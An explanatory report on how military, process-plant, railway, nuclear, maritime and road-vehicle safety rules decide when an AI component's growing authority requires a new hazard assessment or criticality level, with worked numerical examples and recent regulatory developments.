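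Under the directive, a modified version of an approved weapon must go through both approvals again if it differs substantially from the original and falls outside what the officials reviewed. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. New conditions or purposes can therefore require new approvals just as new software can, though officials have to judge which differences are substantial. Changing an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also requires both approvals.

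Some weapons are exempt. The main exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Another covers weapons that intercept incoming attacks on a base under an operator's supervision, as long as they fire at objects and not people. These exemptions depend on intended use. A base's automatic drone defences would lose their exemption if commanders wanted to use them to attack enemy troops, even if the software stayed the same.

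CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Under the 2023 text, that confusion could affect whether a weapon receives a senior review.

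According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use, unless a material change has made the system riskier. This could save time when several services buy identical equipment. But if operators gradually stop checking a system's output, a safety officer may struggle to show that a material change has occurred, because the system's design and use case stay the same.

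### Authority in practice

All these schemes depend on an accurate description of what people do. An operator may be able to reject an AI system's output but almost never do so. The system then has more authority in practice than its rating reflects. Under Directive 3000.09, it might avoid senior review because a person formally selects each target.

Workload alone can cause this. Suppose an operator must approve each of a classifier's decisions, and a careful check takes ten seconds. Working without a break, the operator can carefully check 360 decisions an hour, which is enough if the classifier produces 200. If the military adds cameras and the number rises to 800, the operator can carefully check at most 45 per cent of them, although the written procedure still requires human approval for every decision.

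There is pressure to speed up such decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an expected change, set out in revised targeting doctrine, from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. Under MIL-STD-882E, this change could move software from category 3 to category 2. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that assurance does not show how carefully the person checks each one.

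The military standard offers some protection against relying on a weak human check. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against using procedures and training alone to reduce risk. It also ranks them below design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. An engineer who follows this advice would hesitate to keep software in a lower category just because the manual tells operators to pay attention.

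*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US military, would make confidence in an AI system depend on continuing work to maintain it. It calls for repeating validation periodically or after particular events. The European Cockpit Association calls for something similar in aviation.

NASA recommends measuring how often people override an AI system and how long they spend on each task. A low override rate is ambiguous, as was pilots' acceptance of nearly every suggested altitude, but comparing it with an independent audit makes it more useful. Suppose experts re-examine 5,000 of a classifier's decisions and find 100 errors, while the operators overrode only 20. Even if every override corrected a real error, the operators missed at least 80 errors.

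If engineers had put that classifier in category 3 because operators completed its commands, the audit would undermine the rating. The classifier would belong in category 2 if other independent safeguards could still intervene in time, and in category 1 if they could not. In either case, its index for a catastrophic hazard would change from 2 to 1, the more critical level.

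## How do plants, railways and nuclear stations decide that a change needs a new assessment?

A large industrial site makes hundreds of changes a year, and most of them have little to do with safety. Companies therefore use a short check, called screening, to decide which changes need a full assessment. If someone wrongly screens out a change, nobody repeats the hazard assessment and the old criticality level stays in place.

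To compare the screens, suppose a model reads pressures and temperatures and recommends how far to open a valve. At first an operator reads the recommendation and moves the valve. The company then lets the same model move the valve itself, as long as the new setting is within 5 percentage points of the last one an operator approved. The valve feeds a pressure vessel in a chemical plant, controls the brakes on a freight train, sends water to the steam generators in a nuclear station, and cools the engine on a ship.

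### Process plants go back to the earliest stage affected

IEC 61508 is industry's general standard for electronic safety systems. It divides a system's life into phases, from hazard analysis through setting the safety integrity level (SIL), design and testing to operation and disposal. An early text from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1997) made "modification and retrofit" a separate phase.

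That phase begins with a written request describing the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it might affect. One recognised reason is a change in the equipment that the safety system protects, or in how people use that equipment, so a new role can start the procedure. Engineers then do an impact analysis, including enough hazard analysis to show how much earlier work they must redo. If the change affects safety, they return to the earliest affected phase and then repeat the later ones.

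Whether engineers review the safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how far back in the safety lifecycle a change sends them. Replacing a pressure sensor with a different make may send them back only to the design phase. A change that creates a new way for pressure to rise sends them back to the hazard analysis, and they then have to review the SIL. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, a supplier's guide, explains that a competent person or team should write the impact assessment and a different, independent and competent person should approve it.

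IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants such as refineries. It concentrates on the safety instrumented system, which consists of the sensors, logic and valves that shut the plant down when the ordinary controls fail. A company must have a management-of-change procedure to document, review and approve every change to this system, except replacing a part with an equivalent one. The second edition of the standard revised change management, among other subjects, according to a guide from IEC (2020).

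The valve model belongs to the ordinary controls, not the safety instrumented system. TR 5469 would class it as outside the safety function but able to affect it. A company that analysed only changes to the shutdown system could therefore miss the model's new role, even though that system's SIL depends on how often the ordinary controls let the pressure get too high.

Suppose the company will accept a ruptured vessel no more than once in 5,000 years. While an operator moves the valve, the pressure reaches the shutdown point about once in ten years, so the shutdown system must fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. That is within SIL 2, which covers failure rates from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the model takes over the valve and its mistakes bring the pressure to the shutdown point once a year, the system must fail no more than once in 5,000 times, which needs SIL 3. Giving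 the model more authority has raised the level required of the shutdown system, even though that system is unchanged.

The company can't avoid this result by claiming that the model almost never errs. Under IEC 61511, it is not allowed to assume that ordinary controls fail dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it builds them to the standard's safety requirements.

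The second edition also requires plants to compare the actual number of demands during operation with the number they assumed when they set the SIL, and to reassess periodically whether operation still matches the design assumptions. At the old rate of one demand in ten years, the chance of two or more in two years is less than 2 per cent, so two demands in that time would be a strong sign that the assumption no longer held. By then, though, the plant would have run for up to two years with a shutdown system rated too low.

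### Railways judge whether a change is significant

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a common method for assessing changes to railways in the EU. It covers technical and operational changes, as well as organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. A railway that removes the person who checks a model's output may therefore have to screen that change, even if the software stays the same.

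The organisation making the change, called the proposer, is usually a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. Some countries have their own rule for deciding which changes are significant. Elsewhere, the proposer first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer weighs six criteria using expert judgement.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The brake-valve model |
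|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safeguards outside the system | A collision, unless the driver or automatic protection stops the train |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to this organisation | New to this operator, even if other railways already do it |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | One new connection, but a model whose errors are hard to predict |
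| Monitoring | Whether staff can monitor the change throughout its life and step in | Possible if the train records each command and the driver can override it |
| Reversibility | Whether the railway can go back to the old system | Easy at first, harder once drivers have lost practice |
| Additionality | What the change amounts to together with recent ones judged not significant | Depends on what the operator has already changed |

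The regulation does not weight the criteria or set a threshold, so two competent proposers could reach different answers. For example, a proposer who trusts the driver to catch errors will judge the worst case to be less severe than one who does not.

If the proposer judges the change not significant, it keeps a record justifying that decision and, according to the European Commission's preamble to the regulation, uses its own safety method. If the change is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then examines how the proposer applied the process and what it concluded.

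The system used for comparison must have similar functions and work in similar conditions. The brake model's good record as an adviser would therefore not be enough to justify letting it apply the brakes, because the driver was doing that.

A direct estimate can bring in numerical targets like those in aviation. If a technical failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, it must occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for accidents that typically affect very few people and kill at least one. The regulation does not count human operators as part of a technical system, so a model's wrong recommendation does not lead directly to an accident while the driver applies the brakes. If the same model applies the brakes itself, an error might lead directly to an accident, and the model could then face a target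 that did not apply before. Automatic train protection could still break that direct link if it would reliably stop the train.

### Many small changes

Additionality is the most useful of the six criteria for AI components because their authority often grows in small steps. This criterion requires the proposer to consider each new change together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged not significant.

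Suppose the railway raises the model's 5-point limit by a fifth, finds no problems, and repeats this five more times. The sixth change, from 12.4 to 14.9 points, seems modest on its own, but additionality requires the railway to consider the whole increase from 5 to 14.9 points, which nearly triples the limit.

Expanding in small steps is often sensible, because the railway can watch what happens after each one and stop before much harm is done. It would get no such warning from a single jump from 5 to 15 points. Small steps become dangerous when the railway compares each one only with the one before. A good record at 10 points is also weak evidence about rare errors at 15, because the model has never been able to move the valve that far.

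The criterion has gaps. The regulation doesn't say how long a change remains "recent", so a proposer could leave out a change made several years ago. If the proposer decided that an earlier change had no effect on safety, that change isn't "safety-related" and isn't counted. Changes to other systems aren't counted either. If a track owner removes a trackside detector that would have revealed a braking fault, the train operator may have no record of the removal.

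Different kinds of growth are also hard to add together. Aviation has the same difficulty because it too must count earlier changes. A rough measure can help. Suppose the model at the chemical plant controls four valves, can move each by 5 points, and works for an hour between operator reviews. Multiplying these gives 20 units of unchecked movement. The company later adds two valves, raises the limit to 7.5 points, and lengthens the interval to two hours. No single change more than doubles the total, but together they raise it to 90 units, four and a half times the original.

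The measure doesn't account for how dangerous each valve is, so it can't replace a hazard assessment. But if the company records the figure at each full assessment, the next reviewer can compare against a fixed starting point. Comparing only with last month's settings would hide most of the growth.

### Nuclear stations compare changes with the safety report

Nuclear engineers in many countries use IEC 61226 to sort control functions into three categories. Category A functions, such as emergency reactor shutdown, play the main part in keeping an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions support them, for example by acting early enough that a category A function isn't needed. Category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. A function's category sets the minimum class of system that may perform it, and class 1 is the strictest.

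A function's safety category depends on what the station's safety analysis relies on it to do. A model that recommends feedwater settings might have no category, or be in category C. If it starts controlling the feedwater valve and the analysis relies on it to keep the reactor stable, engineers might move it to category B. IEC 61226 covers how to categorise the new function, but the station still needs a rule for when to reassess the category.

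The United States does not base its rules on the IEC categories. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out when the holder of a reactor licence may make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The holder compares the change with the station's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand.

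The definition of a "change" includes changes to how the plant controls a function it was designed to perform. Letting the model move the feedwater valve can meet this definition even if the valve and the model stay the same. The definition also covers the operator actions and response times that the report assumes, so replacing an operator's action with the model's may be a change for that reason too. The rule therefore covers some changes of role that aviation could miss because it starts from the type design.

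The licence holder then needs NRC approval if the change would require new technical specifications in the licence, or if it meets any of eight criteria. Four criteria concern more than "minimal" increases in the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of such an accident or malfunction. Two concern the possibility of a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The other two concern the limits on barriers that hold back radioactive material, and changes to the methods of safety analysis.

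For digital equipment, the possibility of a different result is often the hardest to rule out. Suppose a station has four feedwater valves, each with its own analogue controller, and its safety report covers one valve closing by mistake. If the station replaces these controllers with digital ones that all run the same software, one fault could close all four valves, which engineers call a software common cause failure. Copies of a learned model have the same gaps in what they learned, so an unusual combination of temperatures could lead every copy to choose the same wrong setting. Unless the safety report already covers the loss of all four valves, the licence holder would probably need approval.

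The likelihood criterion is hard to apply to a model that has only given advice because such a model, like most military software, lacks a useful failure history. Engineers may have to use judgement to decide whether the increase in likelihood is minimal.

If none of the criteria applies, the licence holder may make the change without NRC approval. It must write an evaluation explaining why approval wasn't needed, keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. This decision doesn't establish that the equipment's safety classification still fits, because it only settles whether the change needs approval.

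Section 50.59 treats small changes very differently from the way the railway regulation does. The licence holder must read the safety report as though it already included the changes made under the rule since the last update. This keeps the comparison accurate, because engineers assess each change against the plant they actually have, but it also moves the starting point after each change. If a licence holder could justify calling a 20 per cent rise in the likelihood of a malfunction minimal, six successive rises of that size would nearly triple the likelihood, and none of the eight criteria would require the licence holder to consider the total. NRC staff might notice the pattern in the two-yearly summaries, but only after the changes were in place.

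Plants licensed under the newer Part 53 follow a similar process, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval*. It covers changes to programmes and organisations as well as to plants and procedures, so a cut in supervising staff is more likely to be screened.

The NRC is also making the older rule, section 50.59, easier to use. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance, published in November, that removes wording some people read as barring digital changes to reactor protection systems under the rule. The NRC calls that reading a "mistaken impression". The criteria would stay the same, but licence holders might screen more changes to their most critical systems themselves.

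A larger NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change how licence holders apply the rule. They could use calculated risks of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity to show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal, but they would have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection. These changes are a small part of the 553-page proposal, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as possibly the NRC's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

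This would make decisions more consistent for pumps and pipes, whose failure rates engineers know fairly well. For the valve model, the calculation would need estimates of how likely the model is to choose a dangerous setting and how likely several copies are to do so together. An estimate that was too low would make the expansion look harmless. The proposal keeps the criteria on new types of accident and different results, which give some protection against a bad estimate.

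The NRC would also let licence holders change some methods of safety analysis without separate approval, if they follow an NRC-approved programme for testing whether a method is credible. The NRC might therefore not review each new learned model that calculates how a reactor would behave in an accident.

### Ships and the limits of a list

Bureau Veritas, a classification society that sets technical rules for ships and checks that they meet them, grades automation from A0 to A4 in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The cooling-valve model starts at A1, where it only makes recommendations. It would move to A2 if it needed explicit approval for each valve movement. Because it can act without approval, it moves to A3 if the crew always know what it is doing, or to A4 if it informs them only in an emergency.

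The guidelines list five events that may require a new risk assessment: more sensitive data, a more complex system, new regulations, a new operating environment and a significant drop in performance. Greater authority is not among them. An engineer who checked only these five could let the model go from A1 to A3 without reassessing it, because the model and the engine room would not have changed.

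Another provision closes much of this gap. A system should go through a new approval if a change affects its documented operating context, which includes its tasks, modes of operation and foreseeable misuses. In an example for autonomous navigation, Bureau Veritas lists operating without human supervision as a misuse, so a shipowner who later wanted to remove the supervisor would have to change the document and seek a new approval. The company using the system should also choose its own triggers for reassessment, and could include any rise in the automation grade.

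The guidelines also recommend monitoring how much operators rely on the system, which could reveal that a crew had stopped checking it. But these are only recommendations, and they exclude language models as well as machine-learning systems that form part of a larger system. They may not cover the valve model if it is built into the ship's engine controls.

### Who makes the decision

| Setting | Where the screen probably sends the valve model | Who applies it | Who else examines the decision |
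|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Back to the hazard analysis and the shutdown system's SIL | The company's engineers | An independent reviewer, who may be a colleague |
| EU railway | To the full risk process, unless automatic protection makes an error harmless | The proposer | An assessment body, if the change is significant |
| US nuclear station | To the NRC if one error could affect several valves; otherwise to a written evaluation | The licence holder | The NRC, before the change or through later reports |
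| Ship | To a new approval, if the guidelines cover the model | The company using the model | Bureau Veritas |

In each industry, the organisation that wants the change is usually the first to judge how important the change is. It knows the equipment best, and a regulator could not examine every new valve setting. But it also pays for the extra work if it decides a full assessment is necessary.

On railways and in US nuclear stations, an outsider normally examines a change beforehand only if the organisation making it decides that it is significant or meets one of the criteria. Sending a harmless change for assessment wastes time and money, but the assessors will probably discover the mistake. If the organisation wrongly screens out a dangerous change, nobody outside may see its reasoning until an inspector happens to read the file or something goes wrong.

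## How do road-vehicle rules treat driving functions that grow by software update?

Carmakers can send new software to cars that customers already own, so a driving function's role can grow after the car is sold. Engineering standards determine what criticality level the function needs, while vehicle law determines whether the carmaker needs a regulator's permission for the update. Because these tests differ, an update can require a new level without requiring a new approval, or the reverse.

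Engineers and regulators describe automation with the levels defined by SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. Like EASA's AI levels, the SAE levels describe how people and the machine share the work, and they do not set the ASIL.

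### How engineers set an ASIL

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades each hazard on three scales, set out in full in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

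The standard combines the three grades in a table, but adding them gives the same results as long as neither severity nor controllability is zero. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A total of 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which means the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Losing both rear lights is typically an ASIL A failure, while an airbag that inflates for no reason is ASIL D.

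The standard's guidance gives rough thresholds for the classes. A situation that takes up less than 1 per cent of driving time is E2, and one that takes up more than 10 per cent is E4. C1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers should be able to avoid harm, C2 means at least 90 per cent, and C3 means less than 90 per cent.

Suppose a lane-keeping aid can let the car drift out of its lane at motorway speed. The grades below are illustrative assumptions, with severity fixed at S3.

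| Version of the function | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on a few stretches of motorway; hands on the wheel | E2 | C1 | 6 | QM |
| Works on all motorways; hands on the wheel | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Hands off, but the driver watches the road | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Hands off, and the driver may look away | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The first update only adds roads, but it raises the ASIL by two levels. The later updates raise it to the top of the scale, even if the model that finds the lane markings never changes. An engineer who kept the original controllability rating of C1 for the last version would get ASIL B instead of D.

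Some growth in exposure does not change its rating. If drivers increase their use of the function from 15 to 90 per cent of their driving time, the rating stays at E4. Engineers assess exposure for one car, so growth in the fleet does not change any car's ASIL either. For example, this applies to robotaxis in China and the United States. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that their fleets more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles.

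### Why controllability is the weakest assumption

Engineers can estimate severity from crash research and exposure from records of where people drive. Controllability depends on how drivers react, which the driving function itself can change. C1 means that drivers fail to prevent harm in at most one case in 100 (an *m* of at most 0.01 in the earlier calculation). The complacent checker who missed one error in five would be C3. ISO 26262 grades the human check more finely than aviation, which counts it fully or not at all. The finer grade is useful only while it remains accurate.

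The introduction to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. The regulation requires cars to monitor drivers' hands or eyes, but notes that this monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.

An update that makes the software more accurate can make the car more dangerous if drivers become less attentive. Suppose the lane-keeping aid fails once in 1,000 hours and drivers miss one failure in 100, so an uncorrected failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. An update halves the failure rate to once in 2,000 hours, but drivers relax and now miss one failure in 20. Uncorrected failures then occur once in 40,000 hours, two and a half times as often as before. Controllability has also fallen from C1 to C2, so a repeated assessment would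 raise the ASIL by one level.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework that supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It also explains how much a Level 2 design relies on the driver. In a lane-keeping aid, a driver cannot control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so protection against it must meet ASIL D. A limit on the steering force can provide that protection without any camera or learned model. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift, so engineers usually classify it as QM and set a tolerable failure rate, such as one failure in 1,000 hours.

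At Level 3, this division of the problem no longer works. The driver may be reading, so a gentle drift out of the lane can be fatal, and a steering limiter cannot detect the lane. The cameras, learned perception software and controls therefore have to meet requirements that were unnecessary when the driver was watching the road. This may take a redesign as well as more testing.

One way to replace the driver's check is to use several different sensors. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car does not brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters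 without a failure to support the same estimate.

The result assumes that the sensors fail independently, which can stop being true when the operating domain widens. If an update allowed driving in snow, and snow blinded all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the car would fail to brake at least that often. That is about nine times the estimate, even though each sensor's own failure rate might rise only slightly.

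### What the impact analysis reopens

ISO 26262 has carmakers begin with an impact analysis when they reuse an "item", meaning one or more systems that perform a vehicle function. Engineers decide whether the item is new, modified, or unchanged but in a new environment. They then identify what has changed, including how and where people will use the item, and work out which earlier safety activities to repeat. If the changes could affect the hazards, the engineers return to the hazard assessment and may assign a different ASIL.

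The second version of the lane-keeping aid should trigger this analysis even if the carmaker only edits the list of permitted roads and leaves the code unchanged. But like the aviation procedure, the analysis starts only when someone plans a change.

The new assessment also depends on an accurate description of the item. Engineers following ISO 26262 take the intended behaviour as given and look for departures from it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if a car is not required to adapt to bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the engineers will not derive a safety measure against it. A carmaker that extends a motorway function to country roads therefore has to rewrite the description before it repeats the rating.

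### Hazards without a fault

A learned model can miss a pedestrian even when every chip and line of code works as intended. ISO 26262 is poorly suited to such errors because it calls for developers to correct each fault they find, and no perception system detects every pedestrian. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Under it, developers look for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun, and consider how drivers might misuse the function. They decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, test against that criterion, and keep monitoring after release.

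Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm show how ISO 26262 and SOTIF analyses can treat the same hazard differently. They consider a Level 2 hands-off feature that should switch on only on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. The ISO 26262 hazard assessment rates this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis rates it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, so engineers must still examine the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk is too high, so the car needs a second, different way to confirm its location.

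A hazard graded S2 and C2 is QM under the sum rule only if exposure is E1 or E2. An update that raised exposure to E3 would make the hazard ASIL A, and an increase to E4 would make it ASIL B. A carmaker that had treated QM as "not safety-related" might then have little evidence to build on.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Much of the safety work moves from the code to the data and the tools used in training. A carmaker extending a daytime function to night driving, for example, has to ask whether the training and test data represent the night-time roads where people will use it. Werling and colleagues object that the document assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. They argue that the existing standards do not explain how to do this at Level 3, so a carmaker could follow the guidance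 and still lack a sound error-rate target.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. Developers choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if part of the safety case was no longer true. They must also revise the safety case when the product or its operating environment changes. Suppose a robotaxi's safety case claims that the car can handle any confusing situation by stopping in its lane. That may be reasonable on a city street at 40 km/h but not on a motorway, where traffic approaches from behind at 110 km/h. The developer would have to replace the claim before allowing the car onto motorways, whatever the braking system's ASIL.

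Monitoring can also keep a function inside its current domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a monitor for a self-parking car that combines measurements such as light, fog, rain and speed with uncertainty about the model. It continually estimates how reliable the car's object detector is. A carmaker that widens the domain by loosening such a monitor's limits needs evidence for the new limits as well as for the detector.

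### What UN rules require of an update

Type approval gives regulators in Europe, Japan and many other countries a chance to stop an update, which none of these standards does. Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. Participating countries recognise each other's approvals under UN regulations.

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists what they must record for each update, including its purpose, the functions it may affect, its effect on approved systems, and confirmation that they have tested it adequately. The manufacturer must also assess whether an update adds or enables a function the car did not have at approval. The regulation's text, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, requires the manufacturer to consider whether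 the approval documents need revising, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether the change affects the approval.

The EU has applied these rules in stages, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Since July 2026, they have covered every new complete vehicle whose maker sends post-registration updates that affect approved characteristics. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that an amended version of Regulation 156 also requires a software identification number for such updates. An inspector can use the number to check which approved software a car is running.

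This screen resembles those in rail and nuclear power, and the manufacturer applies it first. It is well suited to expansions by update because enabling a dormant function counts as a change, even if the code was already in the car. Like the nuclear rule, it determines only whether the change needs approval, not whether the old criticality level is still appropriate.

### From assistance to automation

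Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver is always responsible. It requires that drivers be able to control whatever the system does, including when it fails, allowing for their reaction time. Carmakers can achieve this by limiting the steering, monitoring the driver or taking account of the type of road. The regulation makes controllability a legal requirement, though it does not use the ASIL scale.

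At approval, the manufacturer declares each feature's speed range, road type and other conditions of use. The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the car proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the car starts after giving notice. The original text left the detailed requirements for the last kind blank. The manufacturer must notify the authority of modifications to the approved type, such as a change to the system's characteristics. The authority can then accept updated documents, order more tests or require a new approval.

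In the worked example, adding motorways would change the conditions the manufacturer had declared. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel would change how the car checks that they are paying attention. The final version, in which the driver may look away, could not stay under Regulation 171. The function therefore crosses the legal boundary at the same step as it moves from C2 to C3, where losing the driver's attention matters most.

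Manufacturers must also report on their systems at least once a year. The reports include the number of serious crashes, the distance driven, how often the car stopped because the driver did not respond, and how often the system switched itself off. If a significant change affects these figures, the report has to distinguish the periods or versions. A rise in unresponsive drivers after an update would be good evidence that controllability had worsened. But manufacturers do not have to report how often drivers correct the system, so an authority could not calculate *m* from the required figures.

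Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. Its original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. The regulation normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. In ten seconds, the car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

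A carmaker therefore needs sensors with a much longer range and a fallback that works in fast traffic. A software update cannot add that range to an existing car whose sensors lack it. The higher limit also did not raise the permitted speed of any car already approved, because the manufacturer must first show that its system meets the requirements for the higher speed.

Selling more cars can also trigger new requirements, even if each car's function stays the same. The European Commission decided that automated valet parking, which operates at very low speed in a car park, needed additional technical requirements before manufacturers could obtain approval to sell it in unlimited numbers. This is one of the few rules that depend on fleet size, which is not a factor in the ASIL.

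### The new global rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must have audited safety management, credible tests and continuous monitoring in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) calls the safety case central to the approach. *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) says the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. That suits a system whose role grows, because a manufacturer can still pass an old test long after its safety argument has gone out of date.

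The rules consist of two texts with different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation, which countries still have to bring into national law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can adopt all or part of the regulation, or give notice that it cannot. The other text, UN Regulation 185, provides for type approval and is not yet in force. UN News expected the new framework to take effect about a month after adoption, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

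In May 2026 the forum's working group listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators are also discussing end-to-end systems, in which one learned model handles most of the path from camera image to steering command. Japan's summary of the discussion, also on GlobalAutoRegs, reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally applies to these systems and lists retraining among the topics under study. Retraining such a model to handle a new road type could change its behaviour on the old ones, so the manufacturer would have reason to re-examine its behaviour on both.

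China published its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 in July 2026. It will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

### Certification and recall in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a design before sale, and its standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A manufacturer can therefore release a more capable driving function without first showing NHTSA a hazard assessment. ISO 26262 is voluntary, although many suppliers and carmakers use it. If NHTSA later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can seek a recall, and the remedy is often another software update.

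Tesla's recall of about two million US cars in December 2023 was in effect a late review of controllability. NHTSA had concluded that the driver-attention controls on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars an update with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Customers had by then been using Autopilot for more than eight years.

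Under type approval, an authority can examine an expanded driving function before anyone is exposed to it, if the manufacturer reports the change. Self-certification lets useful improvements reach drivers sooner, but the regulator usually needs evidence from the road before it can act. Adopting the global technical regulation would not necessarily end this difference because, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, countries can implement it through either system.

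### Two recent expansions

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began driverless freeway tests in Phoenix in January 2024, with employees as passengers. In March 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion that included freeways, despite objections from local governments. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described freeway driving as easy to learn but very hard to master without a human backup.

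Waymo's published safety data at the time covered 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025 and showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than a human benchmark. The benchmark covered surface streets, so the result was much weaker evidence about freeways. Higher speeds make crashes more severe, and a car that stops when it is unsure creates a different hazard on a freeway. The long trial with employees was a sensible response to both problems, although it covered far fewer miles.

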